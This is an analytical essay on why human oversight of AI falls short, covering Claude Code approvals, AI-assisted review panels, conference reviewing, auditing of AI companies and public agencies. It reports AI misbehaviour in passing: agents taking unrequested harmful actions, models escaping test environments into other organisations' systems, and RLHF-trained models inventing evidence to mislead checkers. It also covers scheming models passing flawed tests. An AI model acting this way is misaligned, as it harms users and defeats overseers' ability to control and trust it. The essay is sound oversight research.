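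The testers also had no stake in the code. A tester who saw the danger could have reasoned that a command run in a test environment would hurt nobody and that refusing it would only delay the work. Programmers with their own files at risk might refuse more often.

Anthropic has some evidence about such programmers from Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session. It found seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the sessions where users approved commands by hand, and in 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This suggests that having something to lose isn't enough to make manual review effective. The evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. The safety systems may also flag the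 two kinds of session for different reasons.

Anthropic published these results while announcing that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It had a commercial reason to want that, since it sells Claude Code and a tool that interrupts people less is more useful to them. The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too wide to be explained by slightly favorable selection, but Anthropic decided which commands counted as dangerous. An independent team could repeat the experiment, offering a random half of the testers a bonus for every dangerous command they refused and warning a random half, chosen separately, that some commands would be dangerous. If the bonus made most of the difference, the testers had been indifferent, but if neither change helped much, they probably hadn't understood the commands.

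### How programmers review an agent's work

In normal use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Claude can also present a plan before it starts a job, and users reject 39 percent of those plans, so they don't simply approve whatever the tool puts in front of them. The difference between the two rates doesn't directly measure care, because most commands deserve approval, and someone may reject a safe plan because they want the job done another way. A plan comes once, usually in ordinary language, when the programmer is thinking about the job, while permission requests come dozens or hundreds of times a day, often during other work.

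Many users have stopped answering permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point switched them off or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and about half have written rules that automatically approve certain commands. Anthropic says that many of these rules are so broad that almost any command can get through. Even an intelligent programmer will catch nothing at this stage with the prompts switched off.

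People then shift to reviewing the agent's plan beforehand or its finished code afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers took shortcuts in this review. They treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and they assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became mentally distant from the code they were supposed to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix.

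Some shortcuts are sensible, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. But an agent may depart from its plan, and tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. If the agent also wrote the tests, a single misunderstanding can cause errors in both the code and the tests. These developers knew how to program but lacked the familiarity with this particular code that people normally get by writing it.

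Auto mode may give reviewers more to read. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted it produce about 25 percent more pull requests, which are batches of changes that a programmer submits for review. Enthusiastic adopters may have been more productive anyway. But if auto mode caused some of the increase, some of the attention people save on permission requests will go into reviewing more code. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs agents overnight so that finished work is ready for its engineers in the morning.

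Incentives matter here too, because the programmer who approves a command is usually the person who wants the job finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations separate these roles so that the overseer doesn't benefit from approving. Programmers have more reason to be careful than Gujarat's auditors had under the old rules, because the files at risk are often their own, though they have less reason when the data belongs to somebody else's customers.

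### Five limits on human supervision

People's judgments also shape AI systems before anyone uses them. For example, a company may ask people to compare two of a model's answers, then train the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in this kind of supervision. Several of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The table sorts the bottlenecks by what is lacking. The examples, the sorting and the last column are rough judgments.

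| Bottleneck | Example | What is lacking | Would a higher IQ help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention and throughput | A rater has 300 answers to judge in a day | Attention | Somewhat |
| Expertise-limited verification | A rater can't tell from reading a program whether it works | Understanding | Yes, but so would training |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | An auditor can't work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently | Understanding | Probably |
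| Biased and context-sensitive judgment | A rater likes an answer better because a third, irrelevant answer is beside it | Neither | With some biases |
| Plural and contested values | Two raters disagree about whether a blunt answer is honest or cruel | Neither | Hardly |

Understanding accounts for two of the five limits and attention for one, but these counts don't measure how much damage each does. Classifying bias as neither is also debatable, since a person who thought harder might notice the irrelevant answer's influence. Mandel's experiments suggested that more able people are better at resisting some biases but not others.

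Intelligence alone would not settle disagreements about values. People's values depend on context, differ between cultures and change over time, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues explain in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*. A more intelligent rater might see more exactly what two people disagree about, but someone would still have to decide whose view the AI system should follow.

The list of five bottlenecks concerns what a person can judge, so it leaves out motive and power. Someone free of all five could still approve a bad system to please a manager. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) use a fuller set of conditions in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An effective overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognize a risk, be in control of their own conduct (not exhausted or drunk, for instance),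 and intend to do the job properly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add conditions that only an organization can supply, such as enough time and clear responsibilities, in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

Faas and colleagues also observed small groups of subject experts (psychologists and computer scientists) who had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many went through the answers one at a time and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches that used their expertise, such as working out where the AI tended to go wrong or making sure that borderline answers were graded fairly. Some of the frustration came from the time limit the researchers set, but employers set time limits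 too.

### Help that makes people agree with the machine

An AI assistant is an obvious way to support overseers. Shi and colleagues tested two forms of assistance on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI model was lying, a plan was safe or a statement was true. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and grouped the judgments into panels of three.

Without help, the panels were right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet model working alone. But the panels correctly answered 36.7 percent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong.

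In one form of assistance, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason, and the person chose. The panels' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 percent. They did better on the questions Sonnet got right, but their accuracy on the ones it got wrong fell to 20.6 percent. In the other form, Google's Gemini model split a question into parts and filled in most of them. The share of Gemini's errors that people corrected fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent.

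This tradeoff is bad for oversight. A panel that always agreed with Sonnet would score 65.3 percent, better than the real panels, but would never correct its mistakes. Help also made people worse at recognizing the unsafe robot plans, with accuracy falling from 89.7 percent without help to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's and 84.9 percent with Gemini's.

Shi and colleagues did not assign people to the conditions at random, so those who had help may have differed from those who did not. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time on questions about lying models, and 16 percent on questions about which reply suited an emotional conversation. Random choice among three answers would be right a third of the time, which suggests a problem beyond careless clicking. The answers were in random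 order and nothing marked Sonnet's top answer, so the wrong answer must have appealed to the human readers as well, and more time or a bonus might not have helped them much.

A lack of understanding therefore seems to limit people more on these questions than with dangerous commands. Even without a misleading assistant, the panels failed to correct 63 percent of Sonnet's errors. That figure overstates the difficulty of everyday checking, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that both people and models often get wrong. The raters also weren't specialists, who would presumably do better on many of the questions without being any more intelligent.

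Better use of the judgments people already make could also help. Someone who always knew whether to believe the panel or Sonnet would have been right on 78 percent of the questions. No method that Shi and colleagues tried came close. On average, even the best methods for choosing between person and machine did slightly worse than always relying on whichever was more accurate overall. Shi and colleagues think it is more promising to show people the evidence an AI has found without its conclusion. An earlier study found that people shown evidence this way relied on the AI more appropriately.

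### Does overseeing AI wear away the skill it needs?

Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves factory operators out of practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the same happens to people who use AI agents, so the problem gets worse with time. A programmer who hands work to an agent writes less code, and so gets worse at spotting mistakes in the agent's code.

AI companies may treat users' approvals as evidence of good work and train the next version on them. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, then even if nobody intends it, training will favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which are harder to check.

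The paper presents no new data, and the evidence it cites varies in quality. For example, it mentions early findings that people's brains show less connectivity when they write essays with an AI system. These findings are weak support because a brain may well be less busy during easier work, and they don't show that the writers lost any ability.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced it, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, they found growths in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without the aid. The patients or the workload may have changed, so the aid may not explain the whole difference.

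A randomized experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) avoids that difficulty, but it concerns learning a skill rather than losing one. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with unfamiliar programming tools. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most.

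All these people were using AI to do a task, not checking its work. A reviewer who reads an agent's code closely may learn from it, as junior programmers learn from reading their colleagues' code. Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", but the evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people lose a skill, or never acquire it, when a machine does the work that requires it. Overseers are therefore at risk to the extent that they check work instead of doing it themselves.

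A search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that they have to authorize as it works. The paper uses this difference to answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The difference is real, but it is too early to know how well people will adapt.

If skill does fade, understanding could become the limiting factor even for overseers who began with plenty of it. Intelligence might slow the loss, but regular practice is a more obvious remedy. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people should sometimes do the whole task without AI, and should record their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and giving people who miss them a break or retraining. Under that rule, the 86 percent of testers who missed Anthropic's dangerous command would have needed one or the other.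 Practice without AI reduces output now for a benefit that comes later, if at all, so a company in a hurry has good reason to skip it.

### Able reviewers with too many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science. A committee of 99 researchers chooses its papers, with help from outside reviewers. Few groups of overseers are likely to be better at hard reasoning.

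The main difficulty for STOC committee members this year is the number of submissions. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800. The public list for 2027 shows 1,665, according to STOC. If three committee members read each paper, the load per member would rise from about 24 papers to about 50. Submissions closed on November 2, 2026, and decisions are due on February 1, so each member would have to read nearly four papers a week on top of a normal job.

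The committee blames AI for much of the pressure. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Before submissions opened, the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules. It adopted several, as experiments:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
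- Authors must give their names and post their papers publicly.
- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work.
- Authors may use AI, but must disclose any substantial use.
- Reviewers may use AI too, with the authors' consent, but remain responsible for their decisions.

Most of these rules save the reviewers' attention. Reviewers don't have to watch an author's talk, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. Some proofs take weeks to check, whereas an expert can often tell within minutes that a speaker doesn't understand the subject. To keep the work manageable, the committee has accepted that it may reject a correct and important proof because its author can't explain it.

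Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tripled in a year, from 20,000 to 60,000. As with overloaded food inspectors, faster reviewers or more of them would help, but doubling their speed or their number would not have kept up with that growth. Nobody yet knows how well the rules work, or whether overloaded reviewers are missing more errors.

AI assistance is the only remaining remedy that can grow as fast as the number of papers. If it affects these reviewers as it affected the people in Shi's study, they will review more papers and agree with the AI more often, including when it has missed a mistake in a proof.

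## What limits the bodies that oversee AI companies

The directors, auditors and officials who oversee AI companies have a harder job than a programmer using Claude Code, who can read each command and refuse it. They have to judge how a company trains, tests and uses its models, including unreleased ones. They mostly see what the company chooses to show them, and few of them can order it to stop.

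### Companies that will hire their own auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, and an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

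On December 3, the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by December 31, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they will "aim" to have the board committees meet. All these pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

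The company will write the standards that the auditor checks, and an auditor who starts on December 31 may wait a month to learn what they are.

The company will also choose the auditor and presumably pay for the audit. Pollution auditors in Gujarat were far more honest when the plants did not choose or pay them. The accord is two pages long, including a page for signatures, and Mascellino's account of its terms includes no right for auditors to see particular records and no duty to publish what they find. Reporting to independent directors is better than reporting only to the managers who run the controls, but it does not guarantee a sound audit, since Enron's auditor also reported to a board committee.

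AI companies have better reasons than those plants to want honest auditors, since a company could lose its customers if its model broke into somebody's computers. But an honest audit could also delay a product worth billions.

### Other ways to arrange an audit

Under SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, the state would have licensed private verifiers. An AI company that passed a verifier's checks would have gained some protection against lawsuits over harm its models caused. Supporters hoped competition among verifiers would lead to better tests, but critics feared it would make them lenient. The bill did not become law that year.

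The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to have independent evaluators test the models that pose the most serious risks. A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption suggests that the drafters expected a shortage of skilled people.

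| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | A committee of its directors |
| SB 813 | The company, among verifiers the state has licensed | The company | The company and the state |
| EU code | The company | The company | The EU AI Office |
| Reviews by METR, a nonprofit | METR and the company, by agreement | METR's donors | The public, except for redactions |

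None of these schemes copies Gujarat's central fund or its random assignment of auditors. A levy on AI companies could pay for such a fund. Random assignment is harder because only a few organizations can do the work, and an auditor who visited OpenAI in March and Anthropic in April would know both companies' secrets. A public body could instead pick the auditor from a short list and require a waiting period between audits of rival companies.

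Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, and his colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies in January 2026. At the lowest level, auditors spend limited time on limited private information. At the highest, their conclusions should hold even if the company tries to deceive them. Current audits are much closer to the lowest level. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR wrote that its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

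### What METR saw and what it could publish

Between August and October 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organization that tests advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no fee, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

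Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main analysis, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

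METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the assessment. Anthropic's reason was that the confidential information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were also commercially sensitive.

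That reason is plausible, because a method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to a rival, and publishing it could make the race more dangerous. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, and an outsider couldn't tell the difference. It helps that METR had the right to say where Anthropic had redacted material and whether a conclusion depended on the missing evidence. It would help more if a second team, perhaps at a government institute, could read the redacted evidence in confidence and say publicly whether it agreed.

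METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

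Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the public statement was a defensible guess. But it left out the doubts about that guess that Anthropic's staff had already written down, and METR judged that the report had understated the acceleration. The staff understood the uncertainty, so the failure was in reporting it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. METR's review may have influenced this statement, but securities law may have too. Anthropic was about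 to sell shares to the public, and misleading investors is illegal, whereas the accord has no penalty for misleading an auditor.

### Can access buy a lenient review?

An evaluator who takes no fee can still depend on the company. Access is very valuable to METR, and Anthropic could reward a friendly review with more access next time. In terms of Tirole's model of bribery, that reward would be a bribe for silence, but one that is legal and easy for the company to give.

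METR's record is evidence that this hasn't happened so far. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for the eleven-week study. Another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), states that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

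But this is one evaluator at one company, and Anthropic may be unusually willing to let critics in. The terms of review also vary widely. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, while the team that studied research speed could question the staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic had relied heavily on non-public evidence for the February report, and that METR did not examine whether it was right to leave this evidence out. If a company can set new terms for each review, it can decide how demanding the next one will be.

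METR's study gives some support to the view that oversight fails for lack of understanding. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very weak evidence about the company's overall progress. A smarter analyst might have found a better measure, but an experiment in which some research teams worked without AI for a month would probably settle more, and only the company could run it.

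### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Overseers outside a company rely on people inside it to tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

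The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported that month. Korbak says that the company objected to how the researchers had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

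Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. Companies need to control secrets, and would give evaluators less access if their employees shared whatever they liked. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals may discourage other employees with concerns, because they can't easily tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe.

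In the earlier volunteer's dilemma example with ten directors, tripling what each director personally loses by reporting raises the chance that all ten keep quiet from about 17 to 57 percent. Real groups probably do better, but directors should still report less often when they have more to lose.

Legal protection could reduce the risk to employees who report dangers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with it. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR. Adding approved evaluators would give employees a clear rule, and companies could still punish leaks to competitors or the press.

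Companies do sometimes report incidents. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents too. In October the White House's AI task force told companies to report such behavior, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But an incident that affects another organization is harder to hide than a worrying result from an internal test, because the victim may notice the incident and no one outside the company sees the test.

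### Doubts inside the companies, and a six-week delay

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the employees think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. "Many" could mean a dozen people or a thousand, so the story is poor evidence of how common these doubts are, though it is better evidence that warnings have reached people who could act on them.

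The companies have responded to some extent. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new one for research on capabilities.

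Anthropic gave something up by taking these steps, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have given up less. The steps may still have little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, as does everyone else's.

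Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and nobody outside the company ordered it. Its management can therefore end the delay at any time, and competition gives it reasons to do so. Anthropic first sold shares to the public eleven days before the announcement, and its filings show about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. With those commitments, it can't fall far behind its rivals for long.

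Antitrust law makes the companies wary of agreeing to slow down together. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The government is well placed to provide that guidance, since the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, helps lead the AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

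A company's directors can in principle stop a release without asking anyone. OpenAI's board used its authority in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. So the directors lacked information, and they could not enforce their decision when they did act. They may have erred by not explaining themselves or winning over the staff, tasks that require political skill more than the reasoning that IQ tests measure.

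### Do public agencies lack skilled people?

The main specialist government bodies for advanced AI in Washington, London and Brussels are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. The argument that these bodies mainly lack skill starts with pay.

In 2025 Anthropic advertised some research engineering jobs at $315,000 to $560,000 a year, before any equity. The UK institute offered its technical staff up to £145,000, or about $190,000, which is high for the British civil service. Most US federal salaries were capped at $195,200. When the EU AI Office recruited its first technology specialists in 2024, their basic pay started at roughly €4,000 a month.

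The agencies also differ in size. In 2025 the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but these included lawyers, economists and administrators. Congress had given CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. The agencies may have grown since, but the companies have grown too, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion.

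Skilled staff have made a difference when companies gave them access. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick for misleading the agent could have taken control of the user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. More people with these skills would surely find more flaws.

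Fixing a flaw in a day, however, costs almost nothing and leaves the product on sale. An agency would need legal power as well as skill to make a company hold back its best model for six months, and CAISI and the UK institute lack that power. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that a US executive order in June 2026 set up a 30-day government review of the models most capable of cyberattacks, but companies can decline to take part and officials cannot block a launch. Trump called the September accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

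The EU AI Office, by contrast, has been able since August 2026 to demand documents, test models itself, require companies to restrict or withdraw them, and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. These powers are too new to have much of a record. The Office is probably the public body most likely to find soon that it can act but doesn't know enough to decide when.

### Smarter staff, more staff or more legal power?

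The weakest step differs from body to body. Some of these judgments are tentative, particularly for the accord's auditors, who have not started work.

| Overseer | Weakest step | Change that would probably help most |
|---|---|---|
| Company boards | Action | Directors whom staff and investors can't easily force to back down |
| Auditors under the accord | Access | A right to see internal evidence, and a fee the company doesn't control |
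| METR | Action | An agency with the power to respond to its findings |
| CAISI and the UK institute | Action, when it is costly for the company | Power to delay a release |
| EU AI Office | Understanding, probably | Higher pay for technical staff |

More staff would help less than the size of the companies suggests. METR's study took one person about 27 weeks. Repeating it twice a year at all six companies that signed the accord would take about seven people, fewer than a tenth of the UK institute's technical staff. They would have to be highly skilled, and testing the models themselves would take many more people. But a government that wanted this kind of oversight could easily afford it, if the companies gave its staff access.

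Whether smarter staff or legal power would help more depends on what a correction costs the company. Suppose an agency sees 60 percent of the evidence it needs, and correctly interprets half of what it sees. Companies make 95 percent of the cheap repairs it asks for, but accept only 10 percent of its requests for a costly delay. Leaving out attention and reporting, the chance that the agency gets a problem corrected is as follows:

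| | Cheap repair | Costly delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agency as it is | 29% | 3% |
| with perfect understanding | 57% | 6% |
| with full access, and power to impose 80% of the delays it wants | 48% | 40% |

Perfect understanding doubles the agency's success with both cheap repairs and costly delays, but its success with costly delays remains low. The improvement with cheap repairs is a good reason to raise salaries and hire more capable people now.

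Legal power would also make ability more valuable. Once the agency has full access and can impose most of the delays it wants, perfect understanding would raise its success with costly delays from 40 to 80 percent. It would also help the agency avoid delaying safe models, an error the table leaves out. A company ordered to delay a model can go to court and call its own researchers as witnesses. The agency would then have to explain to a judge why the people who built the model, who earn several times as much as its own staff, are wrong about it.

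## What happens when AI systems exceed their overseers' understanding

A judge choosing between an agency and an AI company can at least hear both sides explain themselves. That may become harder as AI companies hand more of their research to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that people could become "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand".

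To see how this would affect oversight, we can return to the imaginary distracted office and lower understanding from 0.8 to 0.01, keeping attention at 0.3, reporting at 0.5 and action at 0.6.

| Understanding | Chance of stopping a problem | Gain from perfect attention | Gain from perfect understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.2% | 3.3 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
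| 0.1 | 0.9% | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 0.09% | 3.3 times | 100 times |

Once understanding falls below 0.3, it replaces attention as the binding constraint. When understanding is 0.01, the office stops fewer than one problem in a thousand. Even with perfect attention, reporting and action, it could stop only one in a hundred.

So someone can accept that pay, fatigue and timidity explain most failures at banks and factories, and still expect intelligence to matter most for AI. For enhancement to be the answer, four things have to be true:

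- Oversight of more capable AI will fail mainly because people don't understand what they are looking at.
- Enhancement would raise their understanding enough.
- The other steps already work, or would improve along with intelligence.
- Extra intelligence would help overseers more than it helps the companies they oversee.

### Research that nobody knows how to grade

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the most detailed argument that understanding will fail. It divides research tasks into crisp ones, whose results experts can reliably check, and fuzzy ones, which have no clear test of success. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, human judgment is systematically flawed, so the same wrong answer can look right to nearly everyone.

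Deciding whether a new AI model is safe involves at least two tasks of this harder kind. One is interpreting test results. Developers can't put a model where it could do serious harm just to see what it does, so they test its honesty in harmless settings, study weaker models and look for warning signs in its internal workings. Somebody then has to judge how well the results predict the model's behavior when serious harm is possible.

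Combined evidence can be much weaker than it appears, because the pieces may share a mistake. Suppose ten studies each look for signs that a model is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and each study would miss them 30 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, all ten studies will miss a scheming model about six times in a million. But if there is a 5 percent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, and that assumption would make them all miss, a scheming model has at least a 5 percent chance of passing. That is more than 8,000 times higher, even though each study still misses 30 percent of the time.

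Most sciences eventually recover from shared mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible medium that 19th-century physicists thought light traveled through. Physicists abandoned the idea after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. If researchers share a mistaken belief about a very capable AI system, they might discover the mistake only when it causes a disaster.

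Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make these problems worse, even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under evaluation that it is being tested. Agents with the same training will share errors. Agents will also produce more work than reviewers can read, and some of their arguments may be impossible for people to follow. Apart from the volume of work, which is a problem of attention, these are mostly problems of understanding.

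### Has training on approval already made models misleading?

A well-known experiment seemed to show that AI systems had exceeded their overseers' understanding. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to produce answers that would win approval, using a standard method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They then gave 35 people recruited online three minutes to check each answer to questions about long stories, and gave ten students ten minutes to check each computer program.

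Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent in one version of the reading task and by 18 points on the programming task. The trained models sometimes invented evidence for a wrong answer, or wrote unreadable programs that passed the few simple tests people tried. People earned more for correct judgments, so they had an incentive to judge accurately.

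Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the setup. The training software cut the stories so short that, in about 87 percent of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers during training did not receive the story. When they fixed both faults in one version of the reading task and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the test with human checkers, and they agree that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

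The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. It may show by accident what happens when the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones, which is what Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Even that is doubtful, because accuracy stopped falling once Chandna and colleagues switched to the newer model, before they had fixed the faults. The judge also failed because it didn't have the story, so it needed access to the story rather than more intelligence.

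Newer work suggests that experts can still judge much of what AI agents produce. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents tried to write papers good enough for a leading machine-learning conference. In their own reviews, the agents mostly rated the papers "Weak Reject", while human experts rejected them outright, partly because they used too little data or hand-picked it. However, there were only two case studies, and agents have improved since July.

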